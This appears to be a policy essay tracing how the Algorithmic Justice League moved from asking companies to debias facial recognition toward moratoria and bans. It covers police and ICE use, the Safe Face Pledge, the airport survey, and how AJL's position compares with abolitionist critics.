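In June 2020, during mass protests for racial equality, three large vendors stopped selling facial recognition to American police. IBM left the market altogether, Amazon announced a pause of at least a year, and Microsoft promised to wait for a federal law. *Defund Facial Recognition* quotes IBM's statement that it "firmly opposes" using the technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling, an objection that better accuracy wouldn't remove.

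Campaigners had already used AJL's findings before this. *Gender Shades* appears in an ACLU letter in which Amazon shareholders asked the company to stop selling the technology to police. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to three federal agencies. These citations show that opponents of police facial recognition found the audit useful, but not that companies would have acted differently without it. The protests are an obvious alternative explanation for the timing.

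San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, were among the first cities to ban government use of facial recognition, after campaigns by civil rights groups. According to Toft Djanegara, a coalition of Black youth, sex workers, musicians and a Jewish peace group won a ban in New Orleans. Audits gave such campaigns evidence, but local people did the organising. Some of the people who asked whether the technology should exist cited research on bias, so it is hard to maintain that this research simply distracts from that question.

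### Can an audit count only against a product?

Buolamwini and Gebru's most direct reply to the worry that audits improve surveillance is in *Saving Face*, which they wrote with Raji and others. The group argues that an audit can be a reason to "stall or halt deployment" but cannot by itself justify deployment. They were responding partly to proposed laws that would have used results from audits such as *Gender Shades* to certify products. They wrote that passing an audit should be "a very low bar", and warned that an audit can make a harmful task, such as gender classification, seem normal.

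Their reasoning is sound. An audit needs only one bad result to show that a product fails some people, but a good result on 80 celebrities can't show that it works for everyone, let alone that police should use it. Auditors don't control what others do with their results, though. Amazon answered the 2019 audit with favourable figures of its own, and a company that passes an outside audit can advertise the result.

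Publicity can also make later audits harder. IBM removed facial recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its product behind an expensive paywall after Raji and Buolamwini tested it. This keeps casual users away from flawed software, but business customers may keep using it while outsiders can no longer afford to check it.

### Police and immigration agents in 2026

The vendors' 2020 promises did not end police use, as the arrests of Dillon in 2023 and Osorio in 2024 show. Some places have since added restrictions. Blake (2026) reports in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee's criminal justice* that Milwaukee's police no longer use facial recognition, although cases that involved it are still in the courts. Guerrero (2026) describes new New York City bills on face and voice scans in businesses and homes in *Fearing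 Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*. Members of Congress reintroduced a moratorium bill on 25 September 2026. Mills (2026) explains in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* that it would stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and make some grants to states conditional on matching bans.

By July 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had expanded its use of facial recognition and was using technology from border checks to identify people on American streets, according to Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025). ICE agents use a phone tool called Mobile Fortify, which Gurmu and colleagues describe in Minnesota.

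ICE now wants to give local police a similar tool. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that more than a thousand agencies could get an app to check a person's immigration status. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) puts the number at over 1,200 police departments in 32 states. Some local police already have access, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026).

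This is good evidence for Hassein's prediction about who would control the technology, but it doesn't show that AJL's audits improved ICE's tools, and none of these reports makes that connection. Better accuracy would protect citizens and legal residents whom the app might otherwise misidentify, but it would also help agents find more of the immigrants they want to deport.

### Why error rates are a weak basis for a ban

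Suppose police run 100,000 searches a year and 1% of them lead officers to investigate an innocent person, for a total of 1,000 people. If a vendor cuts the rate to 0.1%, the number falls to 100, and the argument for a ban based on those mistakes becomes much weaker. But if police respond to the better software by running ten times as many searches, 1,000 innocent people would again come under suspicion each year. A defender of the technology could then reply that many more searches had also found the right person.

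Hassein called for a ban on "such unreliable surveillance technologies", but the essay's main argument applies more strongly to reliable ones. Hartzog, a law professor, and Selinger, a philosopher, also argue for a ban on grounds that don't depend on the technology making errors. In a passage that appears in Stanford CIS's *We Built an 'Unbelievable' (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*, they warn that unless the technology is banned, people will forget what it is like to be in public without being automatically identified. Hartzog adds that faces are hard to hide, cameras can capture them from far away, and governments already hold databases of names and faces, such as driving licence records. More accurate software makes each of these worries more serious.

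## How far has the Algorithmic Justice League moved toward moratoria and bans?

In 2018, AJL's researchers mainly asked companies to fix their facial recognition software. AJL now mostly asks governments to stop using the technology, at least until they meet strict conditions. Buolamwini has also supported a city ban, but AJL does not call for abolishing every use. A plan she co-wrote in 2020 would let a federal office approve even some police searches.

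### From closing gaps to limiting sales

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru called for debiasing. They acknowledged that accountability should also include consent, and redress for people a system harms, but left both aside.

According to Route Fifty's *Facial recognition* (2018), by November 2018 Buolamwini thought the technology was not ready for widespread use and was also calling on the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to do more to regulate it.

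A month later, AJL and Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology launched the *Safe Face Pledge*, a set of voluntary promises for companies that sell facial analysis software. Companies that signed still had to test their products for bias and submit them to outside benchmarks, but the pledge's first commitments limited who could buy the software. Companies promised not to supply it to find targets where lethal force might be used, and not to knowingly sell governments anything that escaped public scrutiny. They could sell it to police for enforcing criminal law only if a legislature had publicly considered the potential harms and authorised the use.

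In her launch statement, Buolamwini had already responded to the argument that debiasing helps surveillance. The Algorithmic Justice League quotes her as saying that the technology "regardless of accuracy is not immune to abuse". She wrote that lower error rates might make a system fairer, but that justice also required changes in how people design, deploy, oversee and regulate it. She took this position ten months after *Gender Shades* appeared and before the dispute with Amazon.

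The pledge's supporters disagreed about how far to restrict facial recognition. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithmic auditing company, wanted a ban in "liberty- or life-threatening situations" until the public had debated the technology. Lucas Mason-Brown of Data for Black Lives saw "tremendous potential" for it to help marginalised people, such as by diagnosing illness or finding missing persons, but considered police and government surveillance a serious threat.

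The companies that signed the pledge at its launch were Robbie.AI, Yoti and Simprints, according to Biometric Update's *Algorithmic Justice League calls on facial recognition companies to pledge ethics*. AJL had urged Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Google and Facebook to sign. Buolamwini later told Congress that many prominent vendors had declined when approached directly. AJL and Georgetown ended the project in February 2021.

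### Asking Congress to stop police use

In her May 2019 testimony, Buolamwini asked Congress to stop police from using face recognition and other facial analysis until lawmakers, working with communities, had put regulations in place to ensure responsible, accountable and transparent use. She cited the companies' response to the pledge as one reason, since neither vendors nor police had shown much willingness to regulate themselves.

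The moratorium was one of many measures Buolamwini proposed. She wanted opt-in consent for consumer products and online platforms. For decisions about jobs, credit, housing and healthcare, she wanted agencies to restrict facial analysis until companies showed that it had a sound scientific basis and did not break anti-discrimination law. She also asked for debiasing measures, including independent testing of commercial products and government tests that report results for intersectional subgroups. She wanted legal protection for researchers who investigated bias, because their methods might violate a federal computer fraud law.

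She argued for the moratorium partly because the audited products still did worst on women of colour after the companies had improved them. She also warned that police could use facial analysis to profile people by skin type, a danger that debiasing would not remove and could make worse.

### A licensing office and a city ban

In early 2020, AJL signed a letter against the federal government's facial recognition programmes, according to Open MIC's *Coalition Urges U.S. Government to End Facial Recognition Programs*. On 29 May, Buolamwini and three other computer scientists published *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild* (Learned-Miller, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020), with funding from a grant to AJL. The paper instead called for a federal office modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States.

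The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, and a doctor then decides whether to prescribe it to a patient. Facial recognition would go through two similar checks. The office would first consider a general type of deployment, such as use in shops. A second assessment would cover each deployment, such as the system in one shop.

The manufacturer would have to specify the product's intended use: who would operate it, whose faces it would analyse, where and under what conditions, and which decisions it could support. It could also list prohibited uses. The office would have the final say on which of three risk categories a product belonged to:

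- **Low risk:** sorting personal photographs or adding digital accessories to a face.
- **Medium risk:** unlocking a phone or checking a face for a driving licence renewal.
- **High risk:** matching a suspect against a felony database or judging someone's suitability for a job.

Makers of higher-risk products would have to report statistics on errors and harms. Learned-Miller and colleagues also wanted the office to consider how the technology would affect different groups even if it worked equally well on all of them, because users might still use it in a biased way. They held, as *Saving Face* does, that a poor benchmark result is a warning but a good one does not by itself justify deployment.

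The proposal allowed "categorical bans where deemed appropriate", but it put police searches in the high-risk category, so the office could in principle approve them. Learned-Miller and colleagues counted finding "persons of interest" among the technology's potential benefits. They thought temporary bans provided useful time but "do not represent a good long term solution", because they expire and someone then has to reassemble the expertise to reconsider them. Local laws also left most of the country without protection.

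Eleven days after the proposal came out, Buolamwini testified to Boston's city council in favour of a facial recognition ban. George Floyd, whose killing by police had set off mass protests, was buried that day. In VentureBeat's *IBM walked away from facial recognition. What about Amazon and Microsoft?*, she said that AJL supported "halting face surveillance" and urged Microsoft, Amazon and others to follow IBM in not equipping police with the technology for surveillance, racial profiling and other abuses. Boston passed its ban later that month.

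These positions are compatible if cities can ban their own use while a federal office regulates other uses. But AJL was still asking companies to sign the Safe Face Pledge, which allowed them to sell to police once a legislature approved. So it is unclear whether Buolamwini wanted Boston's ban to be permanent or to last only until better rules existed.

### What Gebru and Raji said in 2020

Gebru took a clearer position. VentureBeat reports that she argued for a ban in a New York Times interview that same week because people could misuse even perfect facial recognition. Closing the accuracy gaps, as she and Buolamwini had asked companies to do two years earlier, would not address that objection.

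Raji talked more about reform. In Science Friday's *Protests Shine Light On Facial Recognition Tech Problems* (2020), she and the sociologist Ruha Benjamin discussed practical steps towards fairer technology, including companies being ready to slow down and governments setting standards that take racial justice into account. These steps are compatible with a ban on police use but don't amount to a call for one.

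### Taxpayers and football fans

In February 2021, Buolamwini signed a coalition letter to President Biden. Kate Ruane of the American Civil Liberties Union wrote that the coalition wanted a moratorium on federal use of facial recognition and wanted to stop state and local governments from buying it with federal money. Common Dreams' *40+ Rights Groups Urge Biden to Halt Federal Use of 'Dangerous' Facial* (2021), which appears to describe the same letter, reports that the groups also supported a bill to write the moratorium into law. One of the groups, Access Now, separately repeated its demand for a full ban on biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. Buolamwini's signature therefore shows that she supported a moratorium, but not whether she would have preferred a ban.

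In January 2022, Buolamwini published an article in The Atlantic titled "The IRS Should Stop Using Facial Recognition". The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, wanted taxpayers to verify their identity through facial recognition from the company ID.me. The IRS said that year that it would move away from using an outside facial recognition service, and AJL's "No Case/No Face" campaign called on people to hold the agency to this, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Our Library*.

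The ID.me campaign took AJL beyond policing and mass surveillance. Taxpayers were verifying their own identities, which many people find less threatening than a police search. Buolamwini later objected that people who need a public service are under pressure to agree to a scan, which she called "coercive consent". AJL also complained that people who used ID.me gave up their right to join a class action against the company. Neither complaint depends on how often the software makes mistakes.

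AJL has also made demands of private organisations. Before the Super Bowl in early 2025, it repeated a call for the National Football League to end facial recognition in stadiums.

### "Even flawless facial recognition"

AJL's plainest reply to the abolitionist criticism is in *Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, Buolamwini's (2024) written testimony for the US Commission on Civil Rights. She argued that "even flawless facial recognition", which she said does not exist, "would still be dangerous". She wrote that more accurate systems "strengthen the surveillance state apparatus". Governments could use them to track people by religion or race, or to find out who had been near an abortion clinic. Hassein had made a very similar argument in 2017.

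One of her examples was Melanie Otis, a public housing tenant with impaired vision. Cameras and facial recognition bought with federal housing money appeared to show that Otis had lent her entry fob to someone else, a minor breach of the rules. She nearly lost her home, but kept it after explaining that the visitor was a friend bringing groceries. A more accurate system would not have helped her if the problem was strict enforcement of a petty rule.

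Buolamwini told the commission that not using facial recognition "remains a meaningful and implementable policy option". She wanted the federal government to stop making it the default for public services and identity checks on travellers. She also wanted government agencies to use it only with clear proof that it was not causing harm or perpetuating discrimination.

This may amount to a ban on some uses. If even perfect identification would be dangerous, a police force would probably struggle to prove that searching crowds for faces causes no harm. But Buolamwini did not say which uses would fail her test, and she also made requests that would matter only if some programmes continued. She asked the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, to improve its signs and announce over the intercom that travellers could opt out of face scans.

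Buolamwini also continued to use evidence of bias. With the algorithm then ranked first on NIST's list for one-to-one matching, West African women aged 65 and over were more than 3,000 times as likely to get a false match as Eastern European men aged 20 to 35. An algorithm lower on the list did much better on these women. She wanted agencies to name their algorithms and publish error rates by race, gender, age and skin colour.

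### The airport survey

AJL began asking travellers about airport face scans in 2023, through what became its Freedom Flyers campaign. By May 2024, other campaigners were using its work to argue for a freeze. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on Pausing TSA use of FRT* (2024) cites Buolamwini's testimony and includes an AJL photograph of a Boston airport sign whose opt-out information was hidden behind barriers. The coalition asked Congress to stop the TSA programme from expanding so that lawmakers could examine it properly.

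In July 2025, AJL published its own survey results in *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025). It had advertised the online survey on social media and in emails and newsletters, and received 864 responses. The researchers excluded those about border checks and airline boarding gates, and focused on flights from March 2024, when the TSA considered its programme fully operational. That left 420 responses covering 91 airports. The researchers also sorted the written comments by hand to count common complaints.

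At most checkpoints, the TSA uses verification against the traveller's identity document. Its faster Touchless ID lanes use identification, with a gallery of people due to fly from the airport that day. The TSA presents the scans as voluntary, but many travellers had a different experience:

- Only four of the 420 said that an officer had asked for their consent.
- 233 (55.5%) saw no sign about opting out, and 311 (74%) received no clear information about the programme.
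- 237 asked to opt out. Of these, 195 succeeded and 29 did not, while the other 13 were unsure.
- Among 174 who did not ask, 83 didn't know that they could, 48 said the scan happened before they had a chance, and 35 felt uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences.
- Of the 192 who described how officers treated them, 130 reported negative treatment and 64 respectful treatment, with two reporting both.

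These figures can't show how often such problems happen to travellers in general. People with a complaint had more reason to respond, which probably makes officers look worse. But AJL also reached many people through a campaign that told them about their right to opt out, so the survey may underestimate how many travellers don't know about that right. Fight for the Future, which campaigns for a ban, says in *Bombshell airport facial recognition report today* (2025) that 80% of those surveyed were concerned about the collection of face data. That figure appears to be the 293 people with general concerns divided by the 365 who expressed any concern. Those 293 were about 70% of all 420 respondents.

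The survey is better evidence that the TSA failed to follow its own policy at a number of airports. Some officers told travellers that the scans were mandatory, or that it was too late to refuse. Signs and information improved after the programme became fully operational, but officers still almost never told people about their right to opt out.

Buolamwini and colleagues called for an immediate halt to facial recognition at TSA checkpoints, so that the public could debate it and the government could address the problems. They would require any later programme to be approved by Congress and opt-in, with a manual identity check always available. Officers would always check children by eye. A federal privacy watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, had recommended in May 2025 that the programme stay voluntary. AJL's researchers thought that an opt-out could not make it voluntary,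 because travellers believed the scans were mandatory and had much less power than the officers.

Accuracy played only a small part in this argument. The watchdog had found that the TSA's one-to-one algorithm produced false matches 5.36 times as often for the most affected group as for the least affected, a far smaller gap than the one Buolamwini had cited for NIST's top-listed algorithm. AJL's researchers reported this figure and still recommended a halt. Their respondents also worried more about privacy, which 141 mentioned in general terms, while 39 mentioned bias and 38 mentioned inaccuracy.

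### A change of mind or of emphasis?

| Date | Document or campaign | Main demand | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | *Gender Shades* | Companies report subgroup errors and close the gaps | Debiasing |
| December 2018 | Safe Face Pledge | No lethal use; police sales only with a legislature's approval | Voluntary limits and debiasing |
| May 2019 | Testimony to Congress | Stop police use until regulations are in place | Moratorium, regulation and debiasing |
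| May 2020 | Federal office proposal | Approve or reject uses according to risk | Regulation, with some bans possible |
| June 2020 | Testimony in Boston | Pass the city's proposed ban | Ban |
| February 2021 | Letter to President Biden | Stop federal use and funding | Moratorium |
| January 2022 | ID.me campaign | Stop using facial recognition on taxpayers | End to one use |
| March 2024 | Testimony to the Commission on Civil Rights | No government use without proof that it does no harm | Regulation, with non-use as the default |
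| Early 2025 | Call on the National Football League | End facial recognition in stadiums | End to one use |
| July 2025 | Airport report | Halt checkpoint scans; Congress must approve any opt-in return | Moratorium |

*Main demands by AJL, its founder or its researchers.*

AJL seems to have changed its emphasis more than its views. Buolamwini was already saying in 2018 that accuracy does not prevent abuse, and AJL was still asking for error rates by race, gender and age in 2025. The main change was from letting companies keep selling their products while they worked on the accuracy gaps, as in 2018, to wanting government agencies to prove that a system was harmless before using it, as Buolamwini did by 2024.

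Buolamwini has mostly explained her shift toward moratoria and bans by pointing to events and evidence. In 2019 she cited the failure of self-regulation, and in June 2020 she said that the protests were making more people reconsider policing and how technology could worsen its abuses. The airport report relied on travellers' accounts. Hassein had made the abolitionist case before any of this and may have influenced Buolamwini, but the similarity of their later arguments doesn't prove that. The protests can't explain the whole shift, because she had asked for a moratorium on police use a year earlier.

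### Where AJL still differs from abolitionists

AJL and abolitionists can support the same city ban or airport halt but want different things afterwards. A licensing office makes sense only if some uses should be allowed. The pledge, the 2019 moratorium and the airport halt all set out conditions for starting or resuming use. Hassein also wants to abolish police and prisons, whereas AJL's demands are about the technology and the people who use it.

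AJL and abolitionists also differ on consent. AJL would accept an opt-in airport programme if Congress approved it and judged it beneficial. An abolitionist could object that volunteers would still help make face scans normal for everyone else. Buolamwini and colleagues themselves warn that people who get used to the technology at airports may find it harder to resist elsewhere, such as in government buildings. An opt-in rule would slow that process but might not prevent it.

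AJL has not said clearly whether it would accept police use of facial recognition to identify people under a strict law. The 2018 pledge and the 2020 proposal suggest it might, but the 2024 testimony makes that reading harder to justify. AJL's call for a halt at airports is the most recent facial recognition demand in its online library, so it is the best available guide to the group's position in 2026. The call does not address the phone scans that immigration agents now carry out on the street, but Buolamwini's 2024 standard would require the government to prove those scans harmless before continuing them.
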